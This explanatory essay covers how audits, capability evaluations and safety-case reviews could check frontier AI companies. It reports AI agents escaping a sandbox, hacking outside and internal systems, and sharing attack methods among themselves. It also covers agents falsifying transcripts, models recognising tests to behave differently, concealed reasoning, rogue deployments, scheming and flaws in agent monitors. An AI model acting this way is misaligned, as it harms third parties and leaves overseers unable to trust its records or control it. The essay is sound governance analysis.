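There is less evidence about the theft of model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model. The July incident offers some indirect evidence, because OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. OpenAI has since added controls on access to model weights. An auditor who checked only whether a policy restricted access might have given a favourable opinion the week before the incident. Finding the weakness would probably have required trying to break in, which is a technical test of the company's network rather than of a model's capabilities.

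### How Volkswagen and Wirecard passed

Both testing and auditing have failed badly in older industries. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed US emissions tests in the laboratory, where a car drives through a fixed routine on rollers. In 2014, West Virginia University researchers published a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, in which they drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. A Volkswagen Jetta and a Passat had both met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides on rollers, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times.

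The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used signals such as the position of the steering wheel to recognise a laboratory test, and ran the emissions controls fully only during the test. For over a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not otherwise approve its 2016 diesel models.

Repeating the laboratory test would not have helped, because Volkswagen's cars would have passed every time. A model that recognises a test could likewise behave differently in real use, even if nobody at the company had planned it. The closest equivalent to measuring emissions on the road would be monitoring the model in use. A compliance audit might also have caught Volkswagen, since US rules required carmakers to disclose software that weakened emissions controls, but the auditor would have had to examine the code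 instead of accepting the company's description of it.

EY gave clean opinions on the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade. The Financial Times began questioning the accounts in 2015 and in 2019 published internal documents suggesting that much of the business was fictitious. Wirecard then hired KPMG for a special investigation. In April 2020, KPMG reported that it could not confirm that the revenue from certain outside partners was real. In June, EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion that Wirecard supposedly held in the Philippines, and the banks there said the documents showing the money were false. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

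EY had reportedly relied for several years on documents from the trustee who was supposed to look after the money, without asking the bank directly. Insiders, journalists, investigators with a narrower question, and finally the banks exposed the fraud. To avoid a similar failure, an auditor of an AI company should get an evaluator's findings from the evaluator, not from the company's summary.

AI auditors may also encounter records that the models have altered. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it checked. The changes were small, but auditors who normally assume logs are genuine now have a reason to doubt them.

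### How quickly findings go out of date

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, GPT-5.5 in April, a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. Suppose an auditor had covered all of 2026 and finished at the end of April 2027, and OpenAI had published her report 30 days later, the longest delay Illinois will allow. Readers would have learned about a skipped step in the February release almost 16 months later, whereas the Midas Project made its accusation within about a week.

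A late finding can still lead a company to fix its release procedure, which usually outlasts any one model, but it does little for people who have already used the model. The company's rules may also change during the year. OpenAI published one framework in May and was rewriting its other main one by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The auditor would have to compare each release with the rules in force at the time, so a single yearly opinion could rest on several sets of criteria.

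Pre-release tests are faster, but they can still finish after internal use begins. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished work on GPT-5 after the company had already deployed it broadly to its own staff. xAI said its outside tests of Grok 4 finished before broad internal deployment. This timing mattered less when internal use mostly meant employees asking a chatbot for help. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that could block internal use, though OpenAI runs that evaluation itself.

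A pre-release result can also go out of date when the company changes how the model works. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but uses more parallel computation to answer. OpenAI generally treats the results for GPT-5.5 as good evidence about Pro, but tests Pro separately where it thinks the difference could materially affect the risk. New tools could matter even more. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent exploited flaws in the product around the model, so testing the model alone would have missed them.

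Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. This applies mostly to findings about the model and its safeguards, since findings about governance last longer. Evaluators can repeat a test soon after a software update, but only if the company tells them about the update and gives them access again.

### What neither form finds

Some hazards fall outside both the rules an auditor checks and the tests an evaluator runs. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but only if the incidents injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running when its models escaped, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t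 cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold. An auditor could therefore have correctly reported that OpenAI had complied with its duty to report incidents.

Capability evaluations can also miss dangers that arise when agents work in groups. OpenAI meant its agents to work separately, and the danger came largely from their sharing what they had learned. An evaluator who tested one agent at a time could have seen an agent look for shortcuts, but not hundreds of agents dividing up an attack. Evaluators could design tests for groups, and giving a group impossible tasks might be a good place to start, because 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They would have to run such a test somewhere the agents could not escape from, and OpenAI had mistakenly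 believed its own agents were contained.

Gradual harm is even harder to detect. Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm among the risks that outside checks should cover. A three-week test before release cannot show what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot every night for a year. An auditor could confirm that the company had a policy on vulnerable users, but someone would have to follow real users over time to learn whether the policy worked.

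Finally, neither audits nor evaluations can reveal much about a company that nobody checks. By late August, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Other developers may or may not have had similar incidents, and the public has no reliable way to find out.

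## Does independent review of a safety case combine the two?

Neither an auditor who finds a skipped test nor an evaluator who finds a dangerous ability normally has to judge whether all the evidence about a model justifies releasing it. A safety case is meant to provide that justification through a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. British engineers have written safety cases for railways, nuclear plants and military equipment for decades, and independent assessors often review them.

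### A small safety case for a model

The developer starts with a top claim about the system and breaks it into narrower claims until a test result or a record can support each one directly. At each step, the developer must also give the argument, which explains why the narrower claims are enough to establish the broader one.

Suppose the company in the imagined release wants to sell its model through its website. The evaluator saw the model reach a network's most sensitive server in three of ten attempts, so the company cannot claim that the model is incapable of cyberattacks. It might write this case instead, with invented test results:

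| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Selling the model through the website, with its safeguards on, will not substantially raise the risk of a serious cyberattack |
| Argument | Claim A covers attacks on well-defended networks, and claim B covers attacks on weakly defended ones |
| Claim A | Even without safeguards, the model cannot break into a well-defended network on its own |
| Evidence for A | No successes in 50 attempts on a simulated network with active defenders |
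| Claim B | The safeguards stop almost everyone who tries to use the model against weakly defended networks |
| Evidence for B | Specialists attacked the safeguards for 200 hours and found no general way around them |
| Assumptions | The company sells the version it tested, the model did its best in the tests, real defenders are as good as the simulated ones, and nobody steals the model's weights |

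Laying the case out like this makes its weak points easier to see. The two extra weeks of training make the first assumption false, so the evidence no longer supports either claim, even though every test result is accurate. Someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards, which would defeat claim B.

The argument is also incomplete. Claim A is about a model working alone, but a skilled criminal working with the model might break into a well-defended network. Repeating the same test would not address this, so the company needs another claim with its own evidence.

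Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar layout on a much larger scale. Its argument about misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) has eight numbered claims, some with several subclaims. One of the eight is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

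### What an independent assessor does

An assessor would do some of an auditor's work and some of an evaluator's on the imagined case.

| Step | Example | Closest to |
|---|---|---|
| Check the evidence | Compare the identifier of the tested model with that of the model on sale | Audit |
| Check the process | Ask whether the people who wrote the case had seen the unfavourable results | Audit |
| Commission or repeat tests | Have another team attack the safeguards | Evaluation |
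| Challenge the argument | Ask why claim A covers only a model working alone | Neither |
| Report what remains doubtful | Warn that the case does not cover skilled criminals | An auditor's qualified opinion |

A safety case also requires reviewers to challenge the argument. An auditor may question whether criteria are suitable, and an evaluator may question whether a task is realistic, but an assessor has to ask whether the claims, if all true, would establish the conclusion.

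Industries give assessors different amounts of power. Under the EU's rules for significant changes to railways, the company proposing a change appoints an independent assessment body, which examines how the company managed the risks and what the company concluded. The company decides how to act on the assessor's report, but must justify any disagreement in writing. In British defence projects, an independent safety auditor examines the safety case and advises the project, which stays responsible for safety.

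British nuclear operators first have a safety case assessed by staff who did not write it. Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation then examine a sample of the case. They can commission their own analysis, such as having contractors repeat an accident calculation with different software, and the regulator can withhold permission if the case does not persuade it. The inspectors work from published principles and numerical targets. The regulator expects any person's yearly risk of death from accidents to be below one in 10,000 outside the site, and aims for one in a million. No regulator has set comparable figures for AI.

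### The standard for self-driving vehicles

UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, is probably a closer precedent for AI because it covers systems that rely on machine learning. UL first published it in 2020. A company that follows it must write a safety case and have someone independent assess it.

The standard lists many subjects that the safety case must address, along with common mistakes, but it sets no pass mark for driving or acceptable number of crashes. A company that leaves out a subject generally has to explain why, so an assessor can object to a missing hazard without having to think of it herself. Once the vehicles are on the road, the company must also track measurements that would reveal a false claim. For example, if its argument depends on the car detecting pedestrians at a certain distance, it has to keep checking that the car does.

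Under UL 4600, the independent assessor can work for the same company, provided they are sufficiently separate from the people who built the product and wrote the safety case. Following the standard is therefore not enough for external assurance. An AI law that borrowed from it would also have to require an assessor from outside the company.

### METR's first review of Anthropic

The most detailed public examples in AI are five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that METR published between October 2025 and November 2026. The first concerned "sabotage risk", the risk that a misaligned model's own actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible. It considered nine ways this could happen with Claude Opus 4, such as the model poisoning its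 successors' training data. It also relied on three general claims about the model: it was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes work done from 20 August to 28 October. METR read the unredacted report, an internal Anthropic team's critique of it, and samples of test data. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability and that Anthropic had told METR about every special tool that would make the model more capable.

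The checklist uncovered a mistake. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for admitting to bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Auditors follow up managers' answers in much the same way.

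Other checks were more limited. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but had interviewed only one before publishing. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computation had gone into the models. It considered running its own test of Anthropic's monitoring software, but decided with Anthropic's researchers that its data was unsuitable. METR had measured the models' abilities before, but the review itself was mostly a check of documents and reasoning.

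METR disagreed mainly with the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning. It thought the model might have learned to recognise a test or conceal a bad goal without reasoning about it in writing. In that case, good behaviour in Anthropic's tests would be weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed. METR still thought this unlikely and judged that it did not change the conclusion.

An early version of the review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version listed 12, three of them significant, because Anthropic had fixed or answered many of the others. This does not by itself make the review weak, since financial auditors also let clients correct errors before the auditors sign. But readers of the published version could not see most of METR's original objections.

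Anthropic also asked METR to comment on the redactions in Anthropic's report. METR found them small, clearly marked and justified on balance, and confirmed which ones mattered to its judgement. This is useful because outsiders cannot see the redacted text to judge for themselves. Anthropic checked METR's text for confidential information and made no changes.

METR agrees in its summary that the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is "low", but in the main text it calls the risk from internal use of Opus 4 "very low". METR probably meant nothing by the difference, but an auditor could not vary the wording like this, because each phrasing in an audit opinion has a fixed meaning.

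### The reviews of 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6 and took about three weeks, from 11 February to 4 March. METR saw all five redacted passages and put more than two dozen questions to Anthropic. This time Anthropic could veto publication as well as redact, but it did not use the veto. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less. It also listed the issues it had dropped after Anthropic's revisions, so readers could see what had changed.

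METR rated its agreement with each of Anthropic's claims. It agreed with three of the four general claims. It was "Uncertain" about the other, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, because the model might recognise the tests as artificial. METR also criticised the main evidence that the model could not do a junior researcher's job, a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, but five had originally said that this was likely or already possible and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

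METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but Anthropic did not have it when it decided to release the model, so it cannot show that the decision was sound at the time.

The difference between a good argument and a true conclusion became clearer in May, when METR (2026) reviewed a different argument, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. It found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. Among other things, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests. An opinion on the safety case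 would therefore have been adverse even though METR's opinion on the risk was favourable, and a reader who heard only one of them would be misled.

Reviewers' access has varied a great deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the October review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic again had a veto that it did not use. The same month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment,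 though it used free computing credits.

The deeper access produced a more pointed finding. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then. Someone checking whether Anthropic followed its safety framework would care at least as much about the threshold as about the level of risk.

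METR has also tested safeguards in separate projects. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR reported this two weeks after the Opus 4.6 review. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI. Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 relied partly on monitoring, so a full assessment would ideally have included such a test before METR reached its conclusion.

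### Templates from the AI Security Institute

In 2024, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute helped the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, write a safety case template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. The developer describes how an attacker might use the model, chooses tasks that represent the difficult steps, explains how it will test the model on them, and only then presents the results. An assessor can look for weaknesses at each stage.

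An inability argument stops working once a model has the ability. In 2025 the Institute and Redwood Research therefore sketched a case for a model that might be trying to steal data from its developer. A team makes the model attack the developer's safeguards as hard as it can, and the developer argues that the safeguards would also hold in real use. The argument fails if the team's elicitation is weak. The Institute's researchers presented this work as templates and sketches, and none of it gives an assessor a standard for how strong the finished argument has to be.

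### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the senior barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably come into contact with a very hot air duct. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the accident, should have identified this danger.

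The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work on the case. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard from the duct, and gave its customer the impression that the job was finished. The Ministry of Defence's project team later accepted the fire risk as tolerable on faulty grounds. Haddon-Cave found that most people involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was safe after more than 30 years of flying.

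The project also had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ never clarified its role, sent a poorly briefed representative to a crucial meeting, and supported BAE's work without reading BAE's reports. A competent auditor could have stopped this by counting the open hazards, but someone would have had to examine the aircraft and understand what they saw to discover that the duct could ignite fuel.

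METR did far more than QinetiQ because it read the reports and disputed them in detail. But its reliance on a few weeks without a major incident was a mild form of the assumption that an old aircraft must be safe. METR handled this better by stating how much the record had affected its confidence. An assessor should also state what the record cannot cover, such as a rare failure or an ability nobody has tried to use.

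### Making the review more adversarial

Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and shortening them, so that people would look for dangers instead of collecting proof of safety. Others have suggested ways to make reviewers do the same.

The simplest approach is to ask a reviewer to argue against the release. In the imagined case, she would get credit for noticing the skilled criminal, not for confirming that the company ran 50 tests. This works only if she has enough time and access to build a serious objection and the company cannot veto it.

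A more systematic version is to search for defeaters, which are reasons that would undermine a claim if they were true, such as "The company trained the model after testing it." The company then has to disprove each defeater, change the product, or openly leave the doubt unresolved. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, proposed reporting confidence as the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified. The list of defeaters is more useful than this score. If eight out of ten have been eliminated, either of the remaining two could still be fatal to the claim, and the count leaves out any defeaters that nobody thought of.

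Reviewers can also state how confident they are in each claim, which shows how quickly small doubts add up. If a conclusion needs eight claims to be true and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all eight are true is 0.95^8, or about 66%, when the doubts are independent, and could be anywhere from 60% to 95% when they are not. This is not an estimate for Anthropic's August report, where some claims act as backups for others, but it shows why a reviewer should explain which claims are essential to the conclusion. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic to make this clearer.

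### Whether others can rely on the opinion

The assessor still needs a way to decide when an argument is good enough, but METR's rating scale would fail the accountants' reliability test. METR calls an issue "critical" if it is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the main conclusion, so the rating depends on how much evidence METR itself needs. Another competent group could read the same report and need more evidence.

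In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues that it is too early to talk of auditing and verification. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove. She would rather outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

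She is right about the hardest claims, but parts of a safety case can be checked now. An assessor can attest that the company described its evidence accurately and that the tested model is the one on sale. Given a list of required subjects like the one in UL 4600, the assessor could also attest that the case addresses all of them, even while experts disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Readers could rely on these statements much as they rely on an audit. The assessor's view that the remaining risk is low would be an expert judgement, and the report should label it as one.

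How far readers should trust that judgement depends partly on whether they can see the reasons for it. They can manage if they can examine the evidence themselves or if the assessor has applied agreed criteria. Readers of METR's heavily redacted assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research had only part of the evidence and no agreed criteria, so they mostly had to trust METR.

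## How have people proposed to join audits and evaluations?

A safety case review starts from an argument the company has written. Brundage and colleagues propose a broader check, which they call "frontier AI auditing". Auditors would verify the company's safety and security claims and evaluate its models and practices against the law, good industry practice and its own policies. They would need confidential information for both tasks.

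### Auditing the whole company

The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, weak information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. They call this an abstraction error. For example, a company might protect its public model well while its staff use a riskier one with wider permissions. It might also connect a model to a new tool after it has been tested, or secure its website and leave the model weights exposed.

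The auditors would look at governance and computing hardware as well as models and the software around them. Hardware matters because records of its use can reveal a training run that the company has not mentioned.

A lead auditor would hire specialists where needed and take responsibility for the whole audit. The audit team would examine governance once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they happened, and use automated monitoring for anything that changes daily. Any certificate would list its assumptions and lapse when one of them stopped being true, so a certificate for the imagined company's model would have lapsed as soon as training resumed.

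### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL). The level indicates how thoroughly the auditors checked, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What auditors could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
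| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of the model, some documents, key staff | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, decision records, samples of logs, staff from several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
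| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring tools; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new ways of cheating |

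An AAL-1 audit is mostly a capability evaluation with some document checks. In a sample AAL-1 conclusion, the auditors report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. In the AAL-2 sample, they have repeated the company's own tests and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", so compliance auditing becomes a substantial part of the work only at AAL-2.

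Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI because outsiders can already do it. They count METR's first review of Anthropic among the earliest examples. But AAL-1 conclusions go out of date quickly and reveal little about the rest of the company, so they want the most advanced developers to move to AAL-2 soon. AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. An AAL-1 auditor might have accepted the imagined company's claim that it had supplied the final version, but an AAL-2 auditor should have discovered that the claim was false.

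In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic later in 2026 probably came close to AAL-2 in length and access, but covered only one subject.

A higher assurance level does not fix poor criteria. Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no accepted set detailed enough for frontier AI. Until someone writes one, even an AAL-3 auditor could spend years checking promises so vague that no company could be found to have broken them.

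### An evaluator as the auditor's expert

Financial auditors often hire actuaries to check a company's estimate of its pension costs, while keeping sole responsibility for the audit opinion. An AI auditor could hire an evaluator on the same terms.

Combining audits and evaluations is appealing because the firms that do them have different strengths. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) rates the four largest accounting firms high on compliance work and on handling secrets, but low on AI expertise. It rates evaluation firms such as METR high on AI expertise but low on compliance work, which they had never done. A company could hire one firm of each kind separately, hire them as a consortium, or hire one that subcontracts to the other.

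Subcontracting seems the best of these because one firm answers for the conclusion, while Homewood and colleagues warn that sharing responsibility can blur accountability. It also means the evaluator works for the auditor instead of the company. An evaluator hired by the company tests what the contract allows, and the auditor sees the results afterwards. If the auditor of the imagined release had hired the evaluator, she could have compared the model identifiers before testing began, and the evaluator would have tested the right version.

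The arrangement works less well if the auditor can't tell good elicitation from bad. Professional exams and standards help auditors judge actuaries, but evaluators have nothing equivalent yet. Brundage and colleagues also worry that a lead auditor could be only a "front" for a subcontractor who does all the real work. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which would at least give them a reason to read the subcontractor's work carefully.

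### Outside reviews of compliance

Homewood and colleagues themselves propose a narrower review than a frontier AI audit, in which an outside reviewer checks whether a developer follows its safety framework. They distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. They avoid the word "audit" because their reviews would be voluntary and usually less formal. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning such reviews.

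The reviewer could use the framework as written or first translate it into specific controls. For example, the imagined company's promise to test the final version could become checks that the model identifiers match, that the tests finished before the approval, and that the executive received the results. Homewood and colleagues suggest three packages.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
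|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | An accounting firm and an evaluation firm | An accounting firm and experts on particular hazards |
| Evidence | Public documents and organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also technical evidence, such as code and monitoring systems |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
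| Effect of a breach | No delay | The company delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas | The company delays some actions until it complies in key areas |

The minimalist package would almost certainly miss the two untested weeks, because it covers organisation charts, not test logs. It would also let the company announce a review without disclosing the result. The package might be a useful rehearsal for the company's staff, but it would give outsiders almost no assurance. The other two packages are better partly because under them a breach can delay a release.

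### Internal audit as a first check

Gomez and colleagues propose a permanent internal audit function that reports to the board. A company could staff it in-house, outsource it, or have an internal chief audit executive work with outside specialists. They see advantages in the mixed version because the company can limit the most sensitive information to its own staff and still gain outside skills and credibility.

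Gomez and colleagues expect audits of models to cost the most and interfere most with releases, because scarce specialists must keep repeating the tests. Governance audits are the cheapest and least disruptive, so a company trying to save money would be tempted to audit only its governance. Gomez and colleagues think a programme covering governance, models and the systems around the models would be the most resilient, because controls in one layer can compensate for failures in another.

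The main advantage of an internal team is that it is already in place when a model is released. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly outside audit would cover about three releases at once.

But internal auditors work for the company, and Brundage and colleagues do not consider them independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. Internal audits can make an outside check cheaper, since the company can fix simple problems first. An outside auditor could also retest a sample of the internal team's work and rely on more of it if the retests confirmed the team's results.

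### METR's pilot at four companies

In a joint exercise in February and March 2026, METR studied whether the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR tested the companies' internal models and studied confidential information about how staff used and monitored AI.

METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

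The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considers an improvement on some of its earlier agreements. But any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its confidential information, so readers cannot tell whether another company did. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though customers and regulators might have found such comparisons useful.

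METR's pilot assessed how much risk companies' agents posed. It went beyond a capability evaluation because METR also examined how the companies monitored their agents. It was not a compliance audit, because its purpose was not to check whether the companies had kept their promises. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

### Which check should come first

METR's finding is a good argument for putting evaluations first, because METR could identify the hazard whether or not any company had promised to prevent it. Even perfect approval records can't show whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. If experts are scarce, they should arguably look for dangers first and check the paperwork later.

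Supporters of starting with audits can reply that a test protects people only if the company runs it properly and acts on the result. Before the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's staff saw an alert and let the test continue. Auditors can also check many promises now, before evaluators agree on how to measure the hazards.

Apollo Research's proposal for outside assessments of training runs, described in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), supports this reply, though Apollo is itself an evaluation organisation. Apollo worries about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer does not want. It expects signs of scheming to appear partway through training and disappear before the final version. For example, a developer might see alarming reasoning, train the model on examples with nicer reasoning, and repeat this whenever the problem returns.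 Each correction may be sensible, but together they could teach the model to hide its reasoning.

Apollo proposes that outsiders test intermediate versions, inspect the training data and review how the developer responded to each warning. That review is close to an audit, and no test of the final model could replace it. Apollo has already tested intermediate versions of an experimental OpenAI model. In one scenario, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. This shows that behaviour can change a lot during training, but not that warning signs disappear, because the later version was worse.

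Brundage and colleagues propose combining audits and evaluations because each depends on the other. Evaluators need someone to confirm that they have the right model and that the company has not omitted a more dangerous one. Auditors who find test results in the company's files need someone to tell them whether the tests could have detected anything.

The Frontier Model Forum is more cautious. It supports outside assessments "where appropriate", as a complement to internal work. If a law required assessments everywhere, many would probably be poor, because there are so few able assessors and no technical standards. The Forum suggests that checking selected parts of the developer's own work may be enough for a model far from a danger threshold. Models near or past one might also need independent tests.

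This is a reasonable way to ration experts' time, but it relies on the developer's judgment that its model is far from the threshold, which is the claim outsiders most need to check. The Forum also represents the companies that would face the assessments. Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, said of such companies, "They kind of write their own rules", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. A modest fix would be for an outsider to check the tests that place a model far from the threshold, and to do more only if they looked weak.

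### Protecting both sides' secrets

Giving reviewers deep access could expose model weights, training methods or weaknesses in a company's security. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure presumably includes suppliers as well as reviewers, so it doesn't show how risky an audit is. Homewood and colleagues recommend logging every file a reviewer opens, limiting each person's access, and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room.

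Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them could train its next model on them. In August 2026, several organisations tried a way to protect both sides' secrets. Google DeepMind (2026) calls it the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The evaluators were AVERI, a nonprofit that Brundage founded to promote frontier AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

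According to MINT Research, Google ran the test by placing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents outsiders cannot read. AVERI supplied encrypted questions from an unused set belonging to the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Both sides approved the code in advance, and the hardware provided evidence that the enclave was running it. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

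The protection was incomplete. AVERI accepted that nobody could inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed the report confirming what the enclave was running. The public also learned nothing about the model's safety, because AVERI gave its findings to Google confidentially and the partners published only the method.

Still, the pilot weakens the argument that secrecy makes outside testing impossible. Encryption increased the computing required by less than 5%, according to the chip maker Nvidia, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. But the model fitted on one chip, and the test used prepared questions. Fine-tuning a large model in an enclave, or letting it attack a simulated network there for hours, would be much harder.

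### People and money

The shortage of assessors is a more serious obstacle. METR's work inside Anthropic occupied two and a half staff for eleven weeks. Repeating it at all six companies in the September accord would take about 165 person-weeks, or between three and four years of one person's time. That would cover only one subject, and few people have the skills to do the work.

Politics may shrink the pool further. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long supported work on AI risk. AVERI does not plan to fill the gap itself. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it is "not trying to be the auditors exactly" and wants its pilots to help others start.

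Brundage and colleagues suggest giving academics extra training and letting unaccredited people do limited technical tasks under a lead auditor. Both measures could add staff fairly quickly, but new recruits would still need time to learn how a frontier developer works.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company just at the Illinois threshold of $500 million. Even cheap audits can add up if each model needs its own. OpenAI released five models or previews between February and September 2026, and auditing all five at AAL-1 would have cost $1.5 million to $3 million by Brundage and colleagues' estimates. A single AAL-2 audit of the company might have been cheaper and more informative. The objection is stronger for smaller developers, because some costs, such as legal work and managers' time, do not fall much with company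 size.

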